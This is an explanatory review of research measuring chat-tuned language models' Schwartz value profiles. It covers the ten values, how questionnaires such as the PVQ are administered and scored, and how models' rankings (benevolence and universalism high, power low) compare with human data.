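# The recurring Schwartz value profile of chat-tuned language models

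## What are the Schwartz values, and how is a model's profile measured?

A large language model learns to produce text from a very large body of writing. Most models in public use are chat-tuned, meaning that developers have trained them a second time to answer users as an assistant would. Researchers now give these models questionnaires that psychologists have long used to find out what matters to people. Several of the questionnaires come from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, whose theory divides human motives into ten basic values. In the models' answers to these, universalism, benevolence and self-direction tend to score near the top and power near the bottom, with tradition, conformity and achievement also low.

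Conclusions from that pattern depend on what the ten values mean and how researchers turn ratings into a ranking.

### The ten values and their circle

In Schwartz's theory, a value is a goal that a person holds across situations and treats as a guiding principle. Some values matter more to a person than others. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human life: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. The table gives the aim of each value and the narrower values into which a later version of the theory divides it.

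| Value | What it aims at | Narrower values in the revised theory |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern for equality and justice; tolerance; nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break social norms | Rules; interpersonal conformity |
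| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition; humility (a border case) |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and for society | Personal; societal |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (a border case) |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Undivided |
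| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Undivided |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |

The rows follow Schwartz's circular order of values, so the last row is next to the first. Neighbouring values share a motive, while opposite values conflict because acting on one usually gets in the way of the other. A person intent on success, for example, will often pass over someone who needs help, but can pursue success and authority together. The circle is divided into four higher-order values. Self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) is opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement), and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

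The evidence for the circle comes from maps of many people's questionnaire answers, in which two items lie close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. Schwartz reports the circular structure in samples from 67 nations. A single model's profile is not enough to test this structure, but the recurring profile fits it, since universalism, benevolence and self-direction are neighbours on the circle and power lies across from them.

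Because the circle is a continuum, the number of values it is divided into is a matter of convenience. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into 19 and reports support for this finer division among 6,059 people in ten countries. Most of the 19 fit within the original ten, but humility and face do not. Humility grew out of items that had counted towards tradition, and face (maintaining one's public image) grew out of power. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) places humility between conservation and self-transcendence, and face between self-enhancement and conservation. However, an early study of language models, *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024), lists face under power and humility under tradition.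 A power score that includes face measures something slightly different from one that excludes it.

The same revision shows that a single value's name can cover several different attitudes. In the older questionnaires, a low score on tradition may come from indifference to religious custom, a lack of modesty, or some of each. Similarly, the older portraits of an achieving person all mention the judgement of others, such as a wish to impress people, so a model that rates them low doesn't necessarily place little value on competence.

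### The four questionnaires

The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) is the most abstract of the four. It lists 56 value terms (57 in a revised version), each with a short gloss, such as "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)", which measures universalism. Respondents rate each term as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important) and −1 (opposed to my values). They first read through the list and pick the values that matter most and least to them, which anchor the remaining ratings. Prompting a model with one SVS item at a time omits this step.

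Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes a person without using the word "value". One of the power items begins "It is important to him to be rich" and goes on to mention money and expensive things. Respondents rate how much like them this person is, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). Schwartz deliberately has respondents compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait. In his proposal for the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), he argues that people who start from the portrait attend to the few features it contains, whereas people who start from themselves think of many traits that the portrait lacks. This argument is about human memory and may or may not apply to a language model.

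| | SVS | PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 | PVQ-RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 56 or 57 | 21 | 40 | 57 |
| Form of an item | Abstract term with a gloss | Two-sentence portrait | Two-sentence portrait | One-sentence portrait |
| Response scale | −1 to 7 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Items per value | 3 to 8 | 2 (universalism 3) | 3 to 6 | 3 for each of 19 |
| Average reliability, ten values | .61 | .57 | .64 | .77 |

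Schwartz's reliability figures for human respondents are values of Cronbach's alpha, which is closer to 1 when answers to the items for one value rise and fall together more closely. The figures are modest in the older questionnaires partly because Schwartz chose varied items to cover the full breadth of each value. All the response scales have more positive options than negative ones. The PVQ has two options for "unlike me" and four for "like me", because pretests showed that people mostly use the positive side.

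Of the four, the PVQ-21 has the most human data, because the European Social Survey has included it every two years since 2002. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents survey scales, notes that the raw codes run in reverse, with 1 meaning "very much like me", and recommends reversing them before scoring. Without this step, the ranking of values is inverted.

How a model ranks the ten values also depends on the questionnaire. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models both the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21 and compared each model's two rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.74. It reached 0.94 for the larger Gemma 3 model but was only 0.42 for the smaller GPT-OSS model. The two forms therefore agree on the broad order, but a difference of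 one or two places on a single form is weak evidence that a model favors one value over another.

### From a prompt to a set of numbers

Human respondents know whom "you" refers to in the PVQ, but a researcher giving it to a model has to specify this in the instruction. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each statement matched the style the creators wanted. This wording avoids the objection that a model has no self to compare with, but it changes the question from what the respondent is like to what its makers intended. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) uses one instruction that tells the model to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state, and another that identifies the test as the PVQ-40 and says it measures ten broad values. The second instruction reveals what Schwartz's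 portraits leave implicit, though a model may recognise the questionnaire anyway if its training text included it.

The original portraits come in male and female versions, so researchers also have to choose which wording to give a model. Song and colleagues rewrote them with "they", and *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses "this person". In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) kept the male version for every model.

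Researchers can send a model one questionnaire item per request or the whole questionnaire at once. Chetvergov and colleagues sent each of the 40 portraits separately. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) did the same, in random order and 50 times over. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues submitted all 57 items of the PVQ-RR together. The full list is closer to what a person sees, but it lets a model fit its later answers to its earlier ones. Separate requests prevent this, but the model then answers each portrait without access to the others.

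Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. How often they do depends largely on the temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is. Chetvergov and colleagues set it to zero and took one answer per item. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), which uses the PVQ-40 in simulations of people, sets it to 0.7 and repeats each prompt 100 times. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues left the commercial products at their default settings, ran the questionnaire ten times per model in separate browser tabs, and averaged the results. Zhang and Han also used repeated trials on the SVS, with answers restricted to a number. *GYROval* (2026) lists their study at more than 50,000 observations from 30 models. Repeated runs of one model measure how consistently it answers a prompt, so a hundred runs are not equivalent to a hundred respondents.

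A rating is easy to read when the model replies with only a digit or one of the six phrases. Since a model may favour whichever option comes first, Song and colleagues showed the scale once from high to low and once from low to high, and averaged the results. A finer method uses the probability that the model assigns to each point of the scale. If it puts 60% on "5" and 40% on "6" (invented figures), the expected rating is 5.4, while the likeliest answer is 5. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses such probabilities for 106 models, but it takes its items from a different questionnaire, the World Values Survey, and relies on its own mapping of them onto the ten values.

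Instead of giving a rating, a model may reply that as an AI it has no personal values, or write a paragraph without a number. Chetvergov and colleagues treat every answer that breaks the required format as missing rather than replacing it with a neutral score, much as GESIS treats people's refusals and "don't know" answers. On a related task, in which models rated responses to everyday and moral dilemmas with the PVQ's six phrases, 14 of the 15 base configurations (models without the second round of training) produced practically no usable ratings. Of the 20 chat-tuned configurations, 14 gave usable ratings more than 80% of the time, while three gave almost none. This lack of usable ratings from base models is one practical reason why research on value profiles is mostly about chat-tuned models. Because ratings can be missing, a profile should come with a count of the answers it is based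 on.

### Centred scores

Respondents use rating scales differently. Some people call nearly every portrait "like me", and others save the top of the scale for a few. Schwartz's argument for correcting this is that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so the researcher needs the importance of each value relative to the others. The usual correction is to centre the scores. With $r_i$ for the rating of item $i$, $n_v$ for the number of items that measure value $v$, and $N$ for the number of items in the whole questionnaire, the centred score is

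$$c_v = \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i \in v} r_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

or, in words, the average for that value minus the respondent's average over everything. A positive score marks a value that the respondent rates above its own average.

The table uses invented numbers for a toy questionnaire with four values, two items each, and a scale from 1 to 6. The third column gives the centred scores for the ratings in the second, and the remaining columns show how changing the ratings affects those scores.

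| Value | Ratings | Centred score | All ratings 1 higher | Only universalism 1 higher | All ratings 2 higher, capped at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 5, 5 | +1.50 | +1.50 | +2.25 | +0.875 |
| Self-direction | 5, 4 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.75 | +0.875 |
| Tradition | 3, 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.125 |
| Power | 1, 2 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.25 | −1.625 |
| *Average of all eight ratings* | | *3.50* | *4.50* | *3.75* | *5.125* |

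For universalism, the first calculation is 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. If the model rates every item one point higher, both averages rise by one and the profile stays the same. The purpose of centring is to give the same profile to two models that differ only in how agreeable they are.

A centred score is always relative to the model's other ratings. When only the two universalism ratings rise, the scores for self-direction, tradition and power all fall by a quarter of a point, although their ratings did not change. In general, a one-point rise in a value's mean rating raises its own centred score by only $1 - n_v/N$ and lowers every other centred score by $n_v/N$. On the PVQ-21, where universalism has three of the 21 items, such a rise in universalism lowers each of the other scores by a seventh of a point. A low score for power therefore does not necessarily mean that a model rejects power, and one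 model can score lower on power than another even if both rated the power items the same.

Missing answers can also shift a model's scores by changing the overall average. If the toy model declined both power items and the researcher dropped them, the overall average would rise from 3.5 to about 4.2, and universalism would fall from +1.5 to about +0.8 even though the model's universalism ratings hadn't changed.

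The last column shows a problem that centring cannot fix. Universalism would now score 7, but the scale stops at 6, so its half-point lead over self-direction disappears and the distance from top to bottom shrinks from 3.5 points to 2.5. A model that answers "very much like me" to most portraits will have a flat profile whose upper ranks depend on a few ratings. Dividing each respondent's scores by their spread would stretch the profile out again, but Schwartz warns that this magnifies the error in individual answers, and it could not recover differences lost to the scale's upper limit.

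Some researchers who study people criticize centring. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* mentions this criticism and repeats its tests with raw scores as a check. Doing the same for models takes almost no extra work, since the raw ratings have already been recorded.

### High in the model's own order, or higher than people?

A model can rank universalism first without valuing it more than people do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that benevolence has a centred score of +0.8 in a model, its second highest, while people average +0.9. The model ranks benevolence high but scores below people on it. It could also score above people on a value it ranks low, such as hedonism, if that came seventh in the model at −0.2 while people averaged −0.5. People in most societies also tend to put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so the top and bottom of a model's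 ranking do not by themselves distinguish it from people.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues compared four models from 2023 with published scores from 53,472 people in 49 nations. They reported that all four gave more weight than the human sample to universalism and self-direction, and less to achievement, power and security. This comparison doesn't show whether security ranked near the bottom or in the middle of the models' own values. The five differences also aren't independent, because centred scores have to balance out, so a model that scores higher than people on universalism must score lower than them on something else.

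The two claims also need different evidence. The raw averages are enough to rank the values within one profile, because centring subtracts the same number from all ten and so never changes their order. A comparison with people requires centring, because a model that simply agrees more would otherwise score higher on every value. It also requires the same items, and ideally the same question, for both groups. In Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' comparison, people rated how much a portrait resembled themselves, while the models rated how well it matched their creators' intentions. Some of the gap between people and models may come from this difference in the question.

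Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026) reviewed personality measures across cultures in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* and found that the PVQ-21 has only partial scalar invariance. Full scalar invariance would mean that equal scores in two groups reflect equal levels of the thing measured. They advise against drawing conclusions from differences in average scores between cultures. A language model differs more from the people Schwartz wrote the questionnaire for than any of those cultures differ from one another, so a gap of a few tenths of a point between a model and a national average is weak evidence of a difference in values.

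## Which values do chat-tuned models rank highest and lowest?

Chat-tuned models most reliably rank benevolence near the top and power at or near the bottom. Universalism also leads on Schwartz's questionnaires, though not in a test built from everyday questions, and self-direction is usually in the top group. The middle of the ranking is much less consistent. For example, security came third in one test of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and eighth in another.

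### The rankings side by side

The table below draws on several kinds of evidence. Chetvergov and colleagues gave the PVQ-40 to a panel of open-weight models. Hyland, Newsham and Prince, in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4o-mini hundreds of times. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, had 44 models rate, instead of portraits, answers to everyday questions. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) includes self-report scores for five Qwen models and a GPT-4 model, and these scores are the main exception to the usual pattern. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, reviewed earlier studies, and their summary of the profile conflicts with some of the other rows.

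| Study | Questionnaire | Models | Published | Highest values | Lowest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadar-Shoval and colleagues | PVQ-RR | Four models from 2023 | 2024 | *Differences from people only:* universalism and self-direction higher | *Differences from people only:* achievement, power and security lower |
| *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* | Self-report, apparently the PVQ-40 | Five Qwen models, one GPT-4 model | 2024 | Achievement at the maximum in all six | Power very low in GPT-4, but not in the small Qwen models |
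| Han and colleagues | Own items, linked to people's PVQ-21 scores | 44 models | 2025 | Benevolence, security, self-direction | Tradition, power, achievement |
| Ye and colleagues | Review of several studies | GPT, Gemini, Gemma and Llama models | 2025 | Universalism, benevolence, conformity, security | Power, achievement |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | PVQ-40 | 14 configurations of open models | 2026 | Self-direction, universalism, benevolence | Power, conformity, tradition |
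| Hyland and colleagues | PVQ-RR, all items in one prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Undated | Universalism, benevolence, self-direction | Power, tradition, stimulation |

Apart from the Qwen results and the row that only compares models with people, four rows rank a model's values against each other. Benevolence is in the top group and power is in the bottom group in all four. Achievement is below the middle in all four, but among the very lowest in only two. Tradition is low in the three individual studies, and Ye and colleagues do not list it as either high or low.

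Other parts of the profile vary by study. Universalism is at or near the top on both full questionnaires but close to neutral in *Value Portrait*. Self-direction is in the top three in the individual studies but isn't on the review's list. Security and conformity vary the most, ranking in the top group in some rows and in the middle or at the bottom in others.

### Scores for all ten values

Chetvergov and colleagues publish PVQ-40 scores for 14 of their 35 configurations, each of which is one model with one fixed set of settings. They do not name the 14, so a base model could be among them. The next table lists these scores alongside results from Hyland and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o-mini the PVQ-RR in five prompt formats, with 300 valid runs of each. The centred scores for GPT-4o-mini come from the format that presents all 57 items in one prompt. Each is the average of the published means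 for the narrower values within a basic value, minus the mean of all 19 narrower values. The scores for tradition and power exclude humility and face, respectively.

| Value | Open models, PVQ-40 | GPT-4o-mini, PVQ-RR | GPT-4o-mini's rank across five formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +0.84 | +0.33 | 3rd to 7th |
| Universalism | +0.81 | +1.49 | 1st to 2nd |
| Benevolence | +0.70 | +1.44 | 1st to 2nd |
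| Hedonism | +0.25 | −0.43 | 3rd to 7th |
| Security | −0.11 | +0.01 | 3rd to 8th |
| Stimulation | −0.15 | −0.52 | 5th to 9th |
| Achievement | −0.37 | −0.27 | 6th to 8th |
| Tradition | −0.64 | −1.55 | 7th to 9th |
| Conformity | −0.64 | +0.04 | 4th to 7th |
| Power | −1.64 | −2.32 | 10th |

The open models' top three values are too close together for their order to mean much. Self-direction and benevolence differ by 0.14 points, and a model's benevolence score would rise by about 0.23 if it rated one of the four benevolence portraits a point higher. Tradition and conformity differ by only 0.002.

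Power's last place is far more secure. Power scores a full point below conformity, so a model would have to rate all three power portraits one point higher to close the gap. The portraits describe someone who wants to be rich, to tell others what to do, and to make all the decisions. GPT-4o-mini also ranks power last in every format, and would still do so if face were counted as part of power.

GPT-4o-mini separates the top values differently. It rates universalism and benevolence more than a point above self-direction, which drops to seventh when the model receives each item in a separate prompt. Even this larger lead understates how strongly the model favours universalism, because its ratings reach the top of the scale. Hyland and colleagues report means from 0 to 5 for a response scale of 1 to 6, which suggests that they subtracted one from every rating. If so, the mean of 5.00 for concern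 with equality and justice is the highest possible. Tolerance averages 4.95 in the same format, while care for nature averages 4.43, so the portraits about nature largely determine whether universalism ranks above benevolence.

The reliability score for the concern items (Cronbach's alpha) is −0.01 because all three received the top rating in nearly every run, leaving almost no variation for measuring how the items relate.

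The table's rankings for GPT-4o-mini and the open models have a rank correlation of 0.72. Song and colleagues found an average of 0.74 between two versions of the PVQ, so the differences between the two rankings do not need a deeper explanation. Conformity differs most, ranking fourth for GPT-4o-mini and ninth for the open models.

Tradition's rank depends partly on whether humility counts as part of it. In the single-prompt format, GPT-4o-mini's mean is 1.75 for following customs but 4.21 for humility. If humility made up half of the tradition score, tradition would rise from ninth to seventh, just below achievement. The open models' tradition score already includes modesty, which is the subject of one of the PVQ-40's four tradition portraits.

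Hedonism ranks fourth among the open models, a less expected result that places it above security and well above achievement. Descriptions of the profile rarely mention it. One of its PVQ-40 portraits describes a person only as really wanting to enjoy life, which a model can endorse without endorsing self-indulgence. For GPT-4o-mini, hedonism ranges from third to seventh.

### Values in everyday questions and answers

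Researchers have also looked for values in texts longer than the brief, abstract portraits. In *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023), Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl prompted ChatGPT, a few months after its release, with the names of values, their definitions, and items from the PVQ-RR, then counted value-related words in its responses. They found little evidence that it favoured particular values. However, every prompt supplied a value, so the test mainly measured whether ChatGPT would write about that value. It could not show which values ChatGPT would rank highest without such a prompt, and it does not contradict the later questionnaire results.

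Han and colleagues designed *Value Portrait* to rank values without using portraits. They collected 104 questions from conversations between people and chatbots, and from requests for advice on Reddit and in the newspaper column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five answers to each question, giving 520 question-and-answer pairs. The researchers then asked 681 people to rate how similar the answers were to their own thoughts and to fill in the PVQ-21. About 46 people rated each pair.

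These ratings determined which value each answer measured. If people with higher security scores tended to say that an answer resembled their own thinking, the answer became a security item, whether or not it mentioned safety. The correlation had to be at least 0.3. The 44 models later rated the same answers on the same six-point scale, using three wordings of the prompt, each with the options in both orders. Han and colleagues averaged the six results and centred the scores.

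Most models scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction and lowest on power, achievement and tradition. The other four values, including universalism, were roughly neutral. This result, from material very unlike a questionnaire, supports much of the profile found with questionnaires but casts doubt on universalism's place at the top.

One possible reason for universalism's drop is that its portraits describe ideals that are easy to endorse, such as equal treatment, tolerance and peace. A model has fewer chances to affirm these ideals when it gives advice about a quarrel or a career. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* offers some support for this. Its ten recent models answered the PVQ-40 and then gave advice on dilemmas in which two values conflicted. Relative to the other values, universalism fell by an average of 0.53 points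 from the questionnaire to the advice, while benevolence rose by 0.64. Both shifts are several times larger than the gap between the two values in the open models' questionnaire scores.

*Value Portrait* has its own weakness, which is the large number of correlations it tested. Han and colleagues calculated 5,200 correlations, one for each combination of 520 pairs and ten values, and found 549 that were statistically significant and larger than 0.3 in either direction. With 46 raters per pair, chance alone would produce about 220 correlations that large, or about 4% of the total. Many items may therefore have no real link to the value they are supposed to measure.

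The items are still informative as a set. Song and colleagues divided the human participants into five groups, estimated the links between answers and values in four of them, and tested those links on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been tested. People gave higher ratings to answers whose associated values matched their own questionnaire profiles. Based on a test that shuffled the data, the probability of a result this strong arising by chance was 0.001. The broad groups in *Value Portrait*, such as benevolence at the top and power at the bottom, are therefore more trustworthy than the score of any single item or a small gap between two values.

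### Do models favour conformity and security?

Ye and colleagues conclude that models tend to prioritise self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) and conservation (conformity and security). They list power and achievement as the values that models oppose. The two questionnaires in the previous table support the conclusion about self-transcendence but give little support to the one about conservation.

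The disagreement matters because conservation and openness to change are opposites in Schwartz's theory. Among the open models, the three conservation values average −0.46 on the PVQ-40, while the openness values self-direction and stimulation average +0.34. GPT-4o-mini also scores higher on openness than on conservation in four of its five formats. Conservation is slightly ahead in the other format, which presents the items one after another in a continuing chat.

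Ye and colleagues cite three studies for their summary: *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), a 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues, and the study by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues. When Hadar-Shoval and colleagues compared models with people, the models scored lower on security, so that comparison is not evidence that models rank security high. Ye and colleagues mention no models that contradict their summary, which they published before the PVQ-40 scores for the open models came out.

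Even so, there is evidence for conformity and security outside the questionnaires, some of it from the same panel of open models. Besides giving the models the PVQ-40, Chetvergov and colleagues had them rate possible responses to everyday and moral dilemmas, then choose between pairs of those responses. A separate language model estimated which of the ten values each response supported or opposed. Each model's profile depended on the values in the responses it rated highly or chose.

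| Value | Rank on the PVQ-40 | Rank from rated responses | Rank from choices between responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The ranks in the second and third columns are much closer to the review's summary than those in the first. Conformity rises from ninth to first or second, and universalism falls to the middle. The three columns cover different numbers of configurations (14, 18 and 23), so part of the shift may come from differences in which models gave usable answers. The scores from rated responses are all within 0.05 of each other, so small changes in them could alter the ranks in that column.

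Conformity's rise may also depend on how the scoring model labels a text. Han and colleagues tested this kind of labelling on samples from ValueNet and FULCRA, two collections of texts with value labels. They asked people how similar the texts were to their own thoughts and compared the ratings with those people's actual values. The original labels matched the results for only 5% of the ValueNet items and 10% of the FULCRA items. For example, advice to obey the law may look like conformity to a reader without especially appealing to people who value conformity.

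*Value Portrait* avoids this problem because its links come from people's own value scores. Most of its 44 models score high on security but only around neutral on conformity. Two methods therefore support security as a priority in everyday situations, while conformity's high rank depends on a machine's reading of the text.

The questionnaire items may also explain the low conformity scores. The PVQ-40 measures conformity with four portraits, of people who think everyone should do as they are told, who avoid anything others would call wrong, who honour their parents and elders, and who are always polite. Developers train chat models to be polite but also to refuse some instructions, and a model has no parents to honour. It could therefore rate politeness highly and still average low on conformity. The published scores are not broken down by portrait, so they cannot confirm this.

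Security is also a mixture. Its five PVQ-40 portraits range from avoiding illness and keeping things clean to having a stable government. The PVQ-RR separates personal from societal security, and most of the instability in GPT-4o-mini's security rank comes from the societal half. The model's mean score for societal security was 1.71 when it received one item per prompt and 4.28 when it received the items in order within one chat, a difference of about half the response scale. A claim that chat models value or neglect security needs to specify the questionnaire and the prompt format.

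### The exception for achievement, and the smallest models

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* gives the strongest evidence against a low rank for achievement. The table shows five of the paper's self-report scores for each model. The number in each Qwen column heading is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Value | Qwen 0.5 | Qwen 1.8 | Qwen 7 | Qwen 14 | Qwen 72 | GPT-4 |
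|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-direction | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Universalism | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Benevolence | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Power | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

The scores appear to be average PVQ-40 ratings divided by six. For example, a self-direction score of 0.54 corresponds to an average of 3.25 over four portraits. If so, all six models gave the highest possible rating to every achievement portrait, including one about a person who likes to impress others, even though they differ on everything else in the table. Qwen 1.8 seems to have averaged exactly 5 on each of the other four values but 6 on achievement. An error in scoring or recording is more likely than a shared preference, although the scores alone cannot prove it. This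 result is too strange to outweigh the other studies, which consistently place achievement below the middle.

The power scores look more believable. GPT-4 appears to have given every power portrait the lowest rating, which fits the usual pattern. However, two small models do not show the profile at all. Qwen 1.8 rated power the same as universalism and benevolence, and Qwen 0.5 rated it above self-direction.

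Han and colleagues also found in *Value Portrait* that, within a model family, larger models had clearer preferences among the values, while smaller ones gave similar scores to all ten. A small model may give similar scores because it cannot tell the items apart well enough to rank them, rather than because it holds the values equally. The recurring order is therefore best established for models large enough to give clearly different answers to different items.

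## How does the models' ranking differ from the one most people share?

Two studies compared chat-tuned models with the same human data. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues report that the models' value profiles diverge substantially from people's. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* concludes that models, on average, largely reproduce the ranking that holds across nations. These findings can both be right because the first study tests how high each value scores and the second tests how the values rank.

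Models rank the values in mostly the same order as people, who also tend to put benevolence, self-direction and universalism at the top and power at the bottom. But models score universalism and self-direction higher than people do and power lower, and the gaps between their scores for different values are often much wider.

### The human ranking

The evidence for a shared human ranking comes first from the SVS. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared ratings from 63 nations. They started with 13 samples that represent, or nearly represent, the adults or workers of a country or region, then checked the result against about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 students in 54. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) later published PVQ-RR results for 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

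The table gives the mean ratings from the 13 samples, followed by each value's rank in each dataset. Schwartz and Bardi centred the ratings on 4 instead of 0. The PVQ-RR ranks come from averaging the published medians of the narrower values within each basic value, leaving out face and humility.

| Value | SVS mean, 13 samples | Rank, 13 samples | Rank, teachers | Rank, students | Rank, PVQ-RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
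| Benevolence | 4.72 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 2= | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 2= | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Power | 2.35 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Nations agree closely on this order. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each sample's ratings with the average of the other samples. Among the 13 main samples, the correlation averaged 0.92 and was lowest for Chile, at 0.80. The average was 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

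The main exceptions were the black African samples, which ranked conformity first and self-direction unusually low. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The lowest correlation, 0.57, came from students in Uganda. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that large, hierarchical households make conformity more useful and leave less room for independence. The PVQ-RR data provide little evidence about these exceptions because Ghana and South Africa are the only sub-Saharan countries among the 49 groups.

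Schwartz and Bardi tentatively explain the shared order by proposing that groups reward the values they need. A group depends first on cooperation among people close to one another, which benevolence supports. It also needs members who work and solve problems, which self-direction encourages with little harm to others. The pursuit of power satisfies the individual but often harms other members. If this is correct, human writing probably reflects the same order of approval, and a model could learn the top and bottom of its ranking from that writing without any developer choosing them.

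The middle of the human ranking depends on the questionnaire, as it does for models. Conformity is fifth in the 13 SVS samples but eighth on the PVQ-RR. It is ninth among the open models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested, four places below its human rank on the SVS but only one below its human rank on the PVQ-RR. Universalism drops to fourth on the PVQ-RR because people score care for nature below their own average, at −0.11, although they score concern for equality and justice at +0.50.

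Groups that rank values in a similar order can also differ in how they rate them. The teachers' and students' average ratings correlate at 0.93, yet the two groups differ significantly on eight of the ten values, and students rate stimulation half a point higher. American students rank benevolence first, as most people do, and rate it only 0.11 above the student average across nations. They differ more on universalism, which they rate 0.48 below that average, or 1.7 times the standard deviation between nations. Schwartz and Bardi therefore recommend comparing a group's ratings with the shared baseline before describing its values, advice that also applies to models.

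### Four models from 2023

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues made this kind of comparison in August 2023 with Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model completed the PVQ-RR ten times, with the prompt about the personality its creators intended. They then tested whether each model's average on each of the 19 narrower values differed from the human median in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data.

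*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* allows a check on their results by printing PVQ-RR scores for six models (GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2) next to the same human medians. In the runs used here, each model answered 300 times as a person with a given title and surname, at temperature zero. The last column of the table compares the models' scores with those medians.

| Value | Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' four models, compared with people | Six models answering under a name, compared with people |
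|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Higher in all four | Higher in all six |
| Self-direction | Higher in all but GPT-3.5 | Higher in all six |
| Power | Lower in all four | Lower in all six |
| Face | Lower in all four | Lower in five, higher in GPT-4 |
| Achievement | Lower in all four | Lower in four, level in GPT-4, higher in the larger Llama |
| Security | Lower in three; GPT-3.5 is an exception on societal security | Higher in three, lower in three |
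| Benevolence | The models disagree | Higher in three, lower in two, level in one |
| Conformity | The models disagree | Higher in three, lower in three |

The models rank universalism and self-direction higher than most people do, and power lower, under two quite different prompts. Their lower ranking of achievement is mostly consistent across the two prompts, but their lower ranking of security is not. According to the abstract of Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' paper, all four models differ from people on self-direction and security, but in the detailed results GPT-3.5 is an exception on self-direction and on societal security.

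Some of these differences follow from others, because centring the scores means that a lower score on one value raises the rest. In the named runs, GPT-4's two power scores are together about 2.7 points below the human medians. Spread evenly over the other 17 values, that gap alone would raise each by about 0.16. GPT-4 scores only 0.07 above people on self-direction, so its low power ratings are enough to explain the difference. Gemini Pro scores 0.75 above people, which is far too much to explain this way.

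In November 2023, the same team ran the questionnaire again, 20 times on each of the four products (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024, *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*). They again report that the models emphasize universalism and self-direction more than people do and power less, and this time they also report lower scores on tradition. This shows that the result is repeatable, but it adds less about chat-tuned models in general because the products, the questionnaire and most of the method stayed the same.

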